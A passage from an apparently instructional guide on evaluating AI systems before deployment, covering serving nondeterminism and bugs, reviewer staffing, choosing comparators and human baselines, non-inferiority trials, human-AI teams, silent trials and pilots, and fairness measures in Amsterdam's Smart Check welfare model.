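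Other people's requests can also change an answer. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy it is. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the effect to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Changing the batch size can change that order. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide between them, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

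Identical inputs can produce different outputs even when the model always picks the most likely word. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), an article from a company that sells code-editing models, gives a figure of 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. With calculations that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 matched, but full consistency added about 34% overhead. Different wording isn't necessarily worse, so an organisation may reasonably accept the variation. It would have more reason to require consistency if two people with identical applications could get different decisions.

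Faults in serving can do more damage. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. One began on 5 August, when the company's software started sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how it spread requests across servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

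Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third made the system overlook the most likely next word, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same request could work once and fail the next time. Willison (2025) adds that earlier serving faults had affected two other Claude models for 56.5 hours.

Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, and that all three problems were bugs. Its own evaluations missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The misrouting would also have been hard to detect from a test score. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, a 500-question test would have about four misrouted questions. Even if all four answers were wrong, the score would fall by less than one percentage point, well within the range of chance. At 16%, about 80 questions would be misrouted,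 but if that raised their error rate from 10% to 20%, the score would still fall by only 1.6 points.

Misrouting also varied by cloud service, affecting at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A buyer who tested Sonnet 4 through Google and then bought it directly from Anthropic would have been relying on results from a different system. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the servers its customers use.

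Time limits and fallback models are designed to keep a system running under heavy load, but they can change its answers. If a document search takes too long, a chatbot may answer without the documents and invent a rule. If the main model is at capacity, the supplier may send some requests to a smaller one. Suppose the main model gets 5% of answers wrong and the smaller one 15%. If the smaller model handles 30% of requests at peak times, the peak error rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15%, or 8%, although a test on a quiet afternoon would show 5%.

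The council can look for such effects by running the same enquiries at quiet and busy times through the connection it will use after launch. It should record which model version answered each enquiry and whether the search finished. It should also test the fallback model separately, because a few diverted enquiries will barely change the overall score.

### Staff as part of capacity

Adding computers is often easier than adding trained staff. The office with 10,000 applications had 1,350 flags to check. If each check takes two hours, that is 2,700 staff hours. If 10,000 applications arrive every month and each reviewer has 120 hours a month for checks, the office needs 23 reviewers. At £25 an hour, the checks cost £67,500 a month.

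If applications grow fivefold to 50,000 a month and the share of faulty ones stays the same, the system will produce 6,750 flags, of which 2,000 will be correct. The table compares four responses, assuming that a two-hour check detects every faulty application and a hurried check detects 60%.

| Response | Staff hours a month | Cost a month | Flags checked | Faults found | Flags left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
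| Hire enough reviewers | 13,500 | £337,500 | 6,750 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Same staff, oldest flags first | 2,700 | £67,500 | 1,350 | 400 | 5,400 |
| Same staff, highest scores first | 2,700 | £67,500 | 1,350 | 675 | 5,400 |
| Same staff, 24-minute checks | 2,700 | £67,500 | 6,750 | 1,200 | 0 |

If the office checks the oldest flags first, 16,200 will be waiting after three months. It does 1,350 checks a month, so by Little's law an applicant who joins the queue then will wait a year. Checking the highest scores first finds more faults, but applicants with lower scores may never be checked, so the office has to decide whether to pay them anyway.

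Of the three cheap options, hurrying finds the most faults and leaves no backlog, but hurried reviewers may also turn down honest people. If they refuse 5% of the 4,750 applicants whom the system wrongly flagged, about 240 honest people a month will be turned down. An office that tracked only its backlog and the faults it found wouldn't notice these refusals.

The office can also raise its threshold. It originally assumed that a wrong flag cost £20, but two hours of checking costs £50 whether the flag is right or wrong. If a missed fault costs £180, the general rule gives a threshold of 50 ÷ (50 + 180 − 50), or 28%. Only the applications that score 50% are then worth checking. At the original volume, checking all 450 of them takes 900 hours and finds 225 faults. The office would have seen this before launch if it had worked out its staffing before choosing a threshold.

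Reviewers may also pay less attention when they see too many alerts, a problem called alert fatigue. In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied how 112 American primary care clinicians responded to reminders in their electronic records. For each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They also accepted fewer when a larger share of the reminders were repeats. But the number of patients they saw made no clear difference, and they didn't gradually start to ignore new reminders.

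That suggests clutter and repetition do more harm than a heavy workload. But the study was observational, and sicker patients tend to trigger more reminders, so doctors may have had good reasons to put some reminders off. The finding is a reason for the benefits office to combine multiple flags about the same applicant into one check.

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Trained staff with real responsibilities may do better, but the result is still worrying for a system such as the school gun detector, because real guns are so rare. If growth brings in mostly sound applications, the benefits office's reviewers may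 miss a larger share of faults even if each check still takes two hours.

The office can include its reviewers in a load test. It could give them a month of old flags at the expected rate, mixed with applications it already knows are faulty, and count how many of the faulty ones they recognise in the first and last weeks. If they recognise 90% at present volume and 60% at five times that volume, the office needs more reviewers or fewer flags before it expands.

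A chatbot still needs staff to handle the enquiries it passes on. In the council's test, it passed 121 of 500 enquiries to an adviser. At that rate, 1,000 enquiries a week would produce 242 handovers, or about 40 hours of work at ten minutes each. If the chatbot is popular and enquiries grow fivefold, the advisers will need about 200 hours a week. If the council can't staff those hours, residents whom the chatbot correctly refused to answer will wait in a phone queue, possibly a longer one than before.

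## Is it better than what it would replace?

An error rate means little unless the organisation knows how often the alternative goes wrong. In the Thai screening study, the retinal system missed about 9% of sight-threatening cases, while the regional specialists missed about 15%. A chatbot that answers 10% of enquiries wrongly might be better than a phone line that few residents can get through to, but it would be worse than advisers who are wrong 3% of the time.

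### Choosing the comparator

The obvious comparison is with the present staff, but an organisation with money for an AI system could also buy better tools for those staff, write a simple rule, buy a rival product or stop doing the task. Suppose the benefits office receives 10,000 applications a month, 500 of them faulty, and has enough staff to check 450 applications. As before, each check costs £50 and each missed fault costs £180. The other figures are invented.

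| Way of choosing what to check | Faults found | Cost of checks | Cost of missed faults | Cost of tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | £0 | £90,000 | £0 | £90,000 |
| Present staff | 120 | £22,500 | £68,400 | £0 | £90,900 |
| Present staff with a checklist | 170 | £22,500 | £59,400 | £0 | £81,900 |
| Simple rule | 210 | £22,500 | £52,200 | £0 | £74,700 |
| AI system | 225 | £22,500 | £49,500 | £5,000 | £77,000 |
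| Rival AI system | 240 | £22,500 | £46,800 | £4,000 | £73,300 |

The supplier of the AI system could truthfully report that it finds almost twice as many faults as staff do and saves £13,900 a month. But it finds only 15 more faults than the simple rule does, and these are worth £2,700, which is less than the system's £5,000 fee. If the office received more than about 18,500 applications a month and the fee stayed the same, the system would save more than the rule.

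The table also shows that using the present staff costs the office slightly more than having no checks, because too few of the applications they pick are faulty. A system can therefore outperform the staff even when the task isn't worth doing. The estimated cost of having no checks is probably too low, though, since more people might send in faulty applications once they learned that nobody was checking.

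The Fragile Families Challenge is a good reason to test the simple rule, which organisations often skip because it seems too crude. Researchers had followed several thousand American families since a child's birth around 2000, and by the time the child was nine they had almost 13,000 pieces of information on each family. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who published the results in 2020, invited other researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They held back the outcomes for some of the 4,242 families and used them to score entries from 160 teams.

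On their scale, always guessing the average scored 0 and perfect prediction scored 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers also ran a regression, a standard statistical method, with only four inputs: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries, many of them complex machine-learning models, did only somewhat better. An agency that knew only that the winning model beat guesswork might have bought it without realising that a regression with four inputs would have done nearly as well. The civil-war models similarly lost their advantage over logistic regression once Kapoor and Narayanan had corrected the leakage.

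Simple rules don't always do this well. A four-input formula can't read an X-ray or answer a resident's letter, and a complex model may not learn much from only a few thousand families. But an analyst can often fit a regression in about a day. If a supplier can't show that its model beats a regression on the buyer's own cases, the buyer has little reason to pay for the extra complexity.

### Making the comparison fair

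The system and its comparator should handle the same cases. Suppose the council's chatbot gets 5% of simple enquiries and 30% of complex ones wrong, while advisers get 4% and 20% wrong. If the chatbot answers 900 simple enquiries and 100 complex ones, it makes 75 mistakes, or 7.5%. If the advisers answer 400 simple enquiries and 600 complex ones, they make 136 mistakes, or 13.6%. The chatbot looks much more accurate although it is worse at both kinds. The council can avoid this by giving both the same enquiries.

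They should also have the same information, tools and time. Microsoft's tests of MAI-DxO show how much this matters. In this diagnostic system, a language model plays the parts of five doctors who debate a case. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game in which the player starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to a diagnosis. Another language model holds the case file and reveals only what the player asks for.

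The researchers had 21 doctors from Britain and the United States work through the 56 most recent cases in the same kind of interface. The doctors had unlimited time but could not use search engines, language models or other online sources. They got 19.9% of the diagnoses right on average, while the most accurate version of MAI-DxO got 85.5% across all 304 cases. The ban was understandable, because a doctor could have found the published answers online. But doctors look things up in ordinary practice, so the test understated how well they diagnose.

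A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, compared MAI-DxO with doctors working both with and without references. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO got 83% of the complex cases right, while doctors got 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online references. Allowing references made the comparison fairer and reduced the system's lead from 61 points to 47, which is still too large to attribute to the doctors' working conditions. On a set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO got 80% right and the doctors 47%.

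MAI-DxO has so far been compared with doctors working alone, and all of those in the 2025 tests were generalists. In practice, a generalist would send many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is with one doctor or a whole hospital team, and Microsoft has not yet tested the system against a team. The journal's cases also included no healthy patients, so the researchers couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who had none.

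A hospital deciding whether to buy MAI-DxO also needs to compare it with the underlying language model, which the hospital could use by itself. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 alone got 78.6% of the cases right. Adding MAI-DxO in its standard form raised this to 81.9%, a difference that could be due to chance, and cut the average cost of medical tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per patient. The system's main advantage over the model alone is therefore lower cost, rather than the higher accuracy that is its main advantage over doctors.

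The people in the comparison should resemble those who would otherwise do the work. Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, compared two doctors with a preview version of o1, an older OpenAI model. It used the hospital records of 76 emergency patients in Boston and covered three stages of each patient's care, according to Smithsonian magazine. At the first stage, on arrival, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases and the doctors in 50% to 55%, according to Medical Brief. With more information, the model's figure rose to 82% and the doctors' to 70% to 79%, a gap that could be due to chance.

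The study behind headlines that AI had beaten emergency doctors compared it with two doctors. Neither was an emergency doctor, as youcanknowthings pointed out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*. Two people are also too few to represent the profession. In Microsoft's 2025 tests, the best doctor got 41% of cases right, twice the average, so a two-doctor study could have come out very differently with a different pair. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro added that the task was to offer a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time.

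Who counts as representative depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which concerns whether AI has reached human-level ability in general, recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For the council, the relevant people are its own advisers, including the new ones. If it asks for volunteers, it will probably get the most confident advisers and set the standard too high.

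Whoever marks the answers should not know which came from the system. In Microsoft's 2025 tests, o3 marked the answers. The same model powered MAI-DxO, the system being tested, so the marking could have been biased towards the system's answers. Doctors therefore marked 112 of the diagnoses too. They disagreed with o3 on five and thought its marking was too strict on four of those, so any bias was probably small.

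The answer key can also favour one side. If the key is the caseworkers' own past decisions, they score 100% by definition, so someone has to check those decisions afresh.

Finally, the comparison should include everything the system requires, particularly the time spent checking its output. Suppose an adviser takes 20 minutes to write a letter. With a chatbot, the adviser spends one minute requesting a draft and eight minutes checking it, but one draft in five is unusable and the adviser has to write that letter from scratch. The average is 1 + 8 + 0.2 × 20, or 13 minutes, a saving of about a third. If half of the drafts are unusable, the average is 19 minutes, a saving of only one minute. A supplier that timed only the drafting would report a saving of 95% in both cases.

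Buyers often can't tell whether a published human baseline, meaning a score for people on the same test, met these conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 49 benchmarks of image-reading models that included a human baseline and found that only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what a developer should disclose: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models. The list would suit most other fields too, and a buyer can send it to a supplier as questions.

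### When "no worse" is good enough

A system that is cheaper or faster than staff may be worth having even if it is no more accurate. In that case, the evaluator needs to show non-inferiority, which means ruling out that the system is worse than its comparator by more than a margin fixed in advance. Showing superiority would instead require ruling out that the system is no better than its comparator.

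A small test will often miss a real difference, so finding no significant difference is not enough to show non-inferiority. Suppose the chatbot and the advisers each get 8% of 500 enquiries wrong. Chance could move the gap between them by about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the chatbot might really be three points worse. If the council's margin is two points, the test needs about 2,900 enquiries for each side to have an 80% chance of passing a chatbot that is exactly as good as the advisers. It would probably need fewer if both answered the same enquiries.

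A large Swedish trial tested non-inferiority in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but Lund University notes that radiologists are in short supply. In the AI group, a system scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to this method and 52,872 to the standard one, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

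The main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, which works out at about 82 and 93 cancers.

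The AI group's rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the standard group's. With so few cancers, the true ratio is uncertain, and the usual calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.65 to 1.18. If a screening service will accept up to 20% more interval cancers, AI-supported screening passes, because the whole confidence interval lies below 1.20. With a margin of 10% it would fail, even though the AI group had fewer interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes increases of up to about 18%. The result also doesn't show that AI-supported screening is better than standard screening, since the confidence interval includes 1.

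The choice of margin is a value judgement. A 20% margin means accepting up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, and a service has to decide whether the benefits justify that risk. In this trial the benefits were considerable. The interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, ecancer reported in January 2026. According to epocrates, radiologists found 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct negative result in both groups.

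The figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have caught, or that would never have made the woman ill. However, the AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds. The result applies only where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the United States one usually does, so a clinic there would need a comparison with single reading.

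Quality can decline over repeated non-inferiority tests if each new version is compared only with the last. Suppose an organisation replaces its system four times, allows a margin of 10% more errors each time, and each new version makes 5% more errors than the one before. Every version can pass, but the fourth makes about 22% more errors than the original process. Suppliers of language models may release new versions every few months, so this could happen within a year or two. The organisation can prevent it by keeping the original process's results and comparing every new version with them.

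### When people work with the system

In many organisations a person will use the system's output and make the final decision. The two together can do worse than the system alone, even if the system is more accurate than the person. Suppose the system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a caseworker working alone is right in 80. The caseworker reviews the system's answers and overrules 15 of them, correcting five wrong answers but replacing ten right answers with wrong ones. Together they get 85 cases right, which is more than the caseworker alone but fewer than the system alone.

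People working with an AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

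In one experiment they discuss, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has got it wrong. Someone who is only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews has no good way to decide when to overrule the AI.

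All of these experiments predate mid-2023, and only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks such as producing text or images, where combinations did relatively better. Newer evidence from medicine is mixed. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. A later randomised trial found a modest improvement when doctors used GPT-4 on cases that unfolded step by step, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

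The Swedish trial suggests one way to get more from combining people with AI. Besides advising radiologists, the AI determined where a second reader would be most useful, which didn't require anybody to judge whether the AI was right. The benefits office could likewise let its model choose which applications an experienced caseworker sees, instead of showing every caseworker a recommendation to accept or reject.

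Staff's own impressions are a poor guide to whether a tool helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. A random draw determined whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

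Those tools are now badly out of date. METR, the evaluation group that ran the trial, started another in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One had avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others declined to take part at all, probably partly because the pay had been cut from $150 an hour to $50.

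The earlier trial may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. One of its participants described holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis of the later trial, estimated speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, though its author deliberately chose some values that favored high speedups. METR (2026) calls surveys of AI users "flawed but useful" because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately, but surveys are cheap.

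An employer can avoid some of METR's difficulties by assigning tasks instead of letting staff choose them, and by recording how long the work takes and how good the results are before anyone gets the new tool. It may not be able to do this later. Once staff depend on the tool, "present staff" means staff who have it, and if asked to work without it they may refuse or may have lost some of the skill, which would make the tool look better than it is.

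### Is matching a flawed process enough?

Some people object that comparing a system with present practice sets too low a bar. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of honest applicants, a system that refuses 4% is better, but it still refuses 400 of every 10,000. An organisation might also stop trying to improve once it has beaten its old process.

An automated system can do new kinds of harm even if its error rate is the same as that of the people it replaces. Caseworkers make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one refuses may succeed with another, but a model makes the same mistake about everyone with the same data. In 2022 the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued that arbitrary decisions become a serious moral problem when one algorithm makes them across so many organisations that a person has nowhere else to go. For example, a job applicant whom one manager rejects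 for no good reason can apply elsewhere, but this won't help if every employer uses the same screening software.

The usual reply is that demanding perfection keeps the flawed process in place, and that this process harms people too. Most organisations have never tested their staff as strictly as they test new software. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND made a similar case for self-driving cars in 2017. They estimated how many people would die on American roads if regulators allowed the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, or waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly every scenario, and hundreds of thousands over several decades in some.

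That result depends on the cars continuing to improve after launch and early crashes not turning the public against them. Benefits software may not improve unless somebody checks its refusals and corrects it. Waiting also has a smaller downside when the present process does little harm, or when a better system is only a few months away.

The reply is also weaker when there is a third option, as tutoring was for the college. If most wrong refusals happen because applicants forgot to attach a document, writing to ask for it may prevent more wrong refusals than any model would.

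A lower total of errors also doesn't mean that nobody is worse off. Suppose that, of 10,000 honest applicants, caseworkers would wrongly refuse 500 and the system 400, with only 100 people in both groups. The system then spares 400 people but wrongly refuses 300 whom the caseworkers would have paid. This matters a great deal if the 300 have something in common, such as a disability that makes their applications look unusual, because the system would then be harming their group while benefiting others. Otherwise, some would say it doesn't matter, since nobody has a right to one particular set of errors.

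An evaluator can find out whether the system is better than the caseworkers by running old applications through it and looking at the cases where the two disagree. Amsterdam could compare its welfare-screening model with its own caseworkers when it piloted the model. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 400 people, 220 of whom applied on paper, and caseworkers would have wrongly refused only 50 paper applicants. If the office leaves paper applications to its caseworkers and gives the rest to the system, the number of wrong refusals falls to 230.

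## What can a silent trial and a pilot show that past data cannot?

Running old applications through a system shows where it would have disagreed with staff, but not whether live cases will arrive in the same form or what staff will do with its answers. A silent trial, in which the system scores live cases but its outputs affect nobody, shows how it performs on live data. To find out what people do with the outputs, the organisation needs a pilot, a limited live use in which the outputs affect people.

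### From past data to wider use

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on past data | How often the system would have been right about old cases | Whether live inputs arrive on time and in the same form | It beats the comparator on recent cases, overall and for each important group |
| Silent trial | Errors on live cases, missing inputs, delays, number of flags | Whether staff act on the flags, and whether anyone benefits | The plausible range for each error rate lies within the limit |
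| Pilot | Effects on decisions, workload and outcomes | Rare harms, slow changes, effects at other sites | It meets the purpose statement when compared with a control group |
| Wider use | Rare errors and gradual decline | What would have happened without the system, unless some cases still go through the old process | Each expansion stays within the same limits |

A test on past data can be badly misleading, as a silent trial in Toronto showed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which children will need surgery for a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 on past images held out of training. From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on new patients without showing its predictions to the doctors treating them. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged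 all 523 kidneys.

The low AUROC was mainly due to a difference in file format, as the training images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were PNGs. The team had suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had a blocked right kidney, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Saving the new images as JPEGs before running the model raised it to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model on the old and new cases together and ran a second silent trial on later scans, where the AUROC was about 0.91.

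Nobody could have found this fault in an archive that contained only JPEGs. If the hospital had gone straight to a pilot, doctors would have received a warning about every child.

A silent trial costs least when the right answer becomes known without extra work. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial in which researchers stored a model's predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months and compared them with how long the patients actually stayed. A benefits office, by contrast, has to pay somebody to investigate cases to find the right answer. A hospital testing a system that detects a dangerous illness must also decide beforehand whether anyone will tell the doctors if the system finds something they seem to have missed.

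Medical researchers increasingly recommend silent trials but have published few. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety a major gap. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for studies of medical AI after development and included only 18, which they sorted into five groups, one of them silent trials. They didn't systematically search regulators' databases or hospitals' own reports, so they probably missed some trials.

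According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a silent trial tests whether inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical. But *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial can't directly establish that a system saves pathologists time, because they never see its output.

A pilot can show how an AI system changes people's work. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) cite a workplace study in which generative AI was expected to save time, but employees were observed juggling more tasks and doing more fragmented work. They add that pilots seldom collect findings in a common format, which makes it hard to compare results across organisations.

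Error rates are harder to measure in a pilot because the outputs can change the outcomes. If a sepsis alarm prompts doctors to treat a patient early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alarm looks false. An evaluator should therefore measure errors in the silent trial where possible and use the pilot to measure effects. The pilot needs a control group of similar cases that go through the old process at the same time. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, note that tracking patients' outcomes without a comparison can't show that the AI tool caused them.

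Chatbots and agents are harder to test silently. The council's chatbot could draft a reply to each live enquiry while an adviser sends the real one, but the resident will then respond to the adviser's reply, not the chatbot's. An agent can log the action it would have taken, but if nobody carries out that action, the evaluator can't see what the agent would have done next. For both, a silent trial mostly tests the first step, so the pilot should start smaller.

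Each stage's results apply only to the version tested. After changing the model, the threshold or the input format, an organisation should run another silent trial on fresh cases, as the Toronto team did.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a silent trial finds 15 errors in 300 cases, or 5%. Chance affects this figure, so the evaluator should also give a 95% confidence interval. The method behind such an interval produces a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated trials. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* cases, the interval is roughly

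*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The estimated error rate here is 5%, with an interval of 2.5% to 7.5%. If the organisation has set a limit of 7%, the trial hasn't shown that the system meets it. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases. With 60 errors in 1,200 cases, the interval would be 3.8% to 6.2%, and the trial would show that the system meets the limit.

The formula fails if the trial finds no errors, because the interval then has zero width. The evaluator can instead calculate the highest true error rate that would still give a 5% chance of finding no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. This is called the rule of three. After no errors in 300 cases, the true error rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 100 errors a month in an office with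 10,000 monthly applications.

How reliably a silent trial measures an error depends on how many cases could have produced that error. In Toronto's second silent trial, the model missed none of the blocked kidneys in girls, and the paper reports its sensitivity for girls as 100%, with an interval from 100% to 100%. But there were only six such kidneys, which is too few for the rule of three to be accurate. An exact calculation shows that a model that misses 39% of such kidneys would still have about a 5% chance of finding all six.

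Even that is optimistic if some of the six came from the same girl. The trial's 75 records of blocked kidneys came from only 28 children. Scans of the same child tend to be similar, so the 75 records provide less evidence than records from 75 different children would.

Rare conditions and small groups determine how long a trial has to last. If 5% of applications are faulty, an office needs 2,000 applications to get 100 faulty ones. If the system flags 80 of those, the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 72% to 88%. If 2% of applications are on paper and 5% of those are faulty, an office that receives 10,000 applications a month would need ten months to collect 100 faulty paper applications.

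### Checking cases that the system passes

To measure sensitivity, staff also have to check cases that the system didn't flag. In the earlier example, the office's system flags 1,350 of 10,000 applications, 400 of them correctly. Suppose investigators also check 300 applications chosen at random from the 8,650 it passed, and find three faulty ones. They would estimate that the system missed about 87 faults in all, with a confidence interval of about 18 to 250. Its sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 62% to 96%.

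If investigators checked 1,200 of the passed applications and found 12 faults, the range would narrow to between 73% and 90%. The sample has to be random, because staff who check only the passed applications that look suspicious to them will miss the kinds of fault that both they and the system overlook.

Random checks can be unpleasant for honest people, especially if they involve a home visit. During a silent trial, investigators can limit the harm by reviewing only the paperwork and agreeing in advance that their findings won't affect anybody's payment. A paperwork review may miss faults that only an interview would reveal, so the office should treat the measured sensitivity as an upper estimate.

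### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can refer it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would replace the caseworker in choosing whom to refer.

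The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. It also wanted the system to avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The city had reason to be careful because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. That scandal involved a risk-profiling algorithm and led the cabinet to resign in 2021.

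*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is little independent evidence on how such systems behave in use. Much more is known about Smart Check because the city gave journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, wrote tests that the city ran on the real data, and the city returned only totals. The city couldn't reproduce all its earlier results exactly, but the differences didn't change the main findings.

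Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model that lets people see how each feature affects the score. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56 as "investigation worthy".

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city admitted that deciding who deserved the label was partly subjective.

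### Choosing a measure of fairness

Lighthouse published these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

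The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate was too much about the model's efficiency.

The false positive share is practical because staff can calculate it by checking only the flagged applications. But it does not account for how many people in each group could be wrongly flagged. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were worth investigating. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. These estimates assume that the labels were right,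 which is doubtful.

### The pre-pilot and the reweighting

Before using Smart Check on anyone, the city ran it on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. According to Pulitzer Center, the team ran the model in May 2022, so this seems to have been a test on recent records with new labels rather than a silent trial on live cases.

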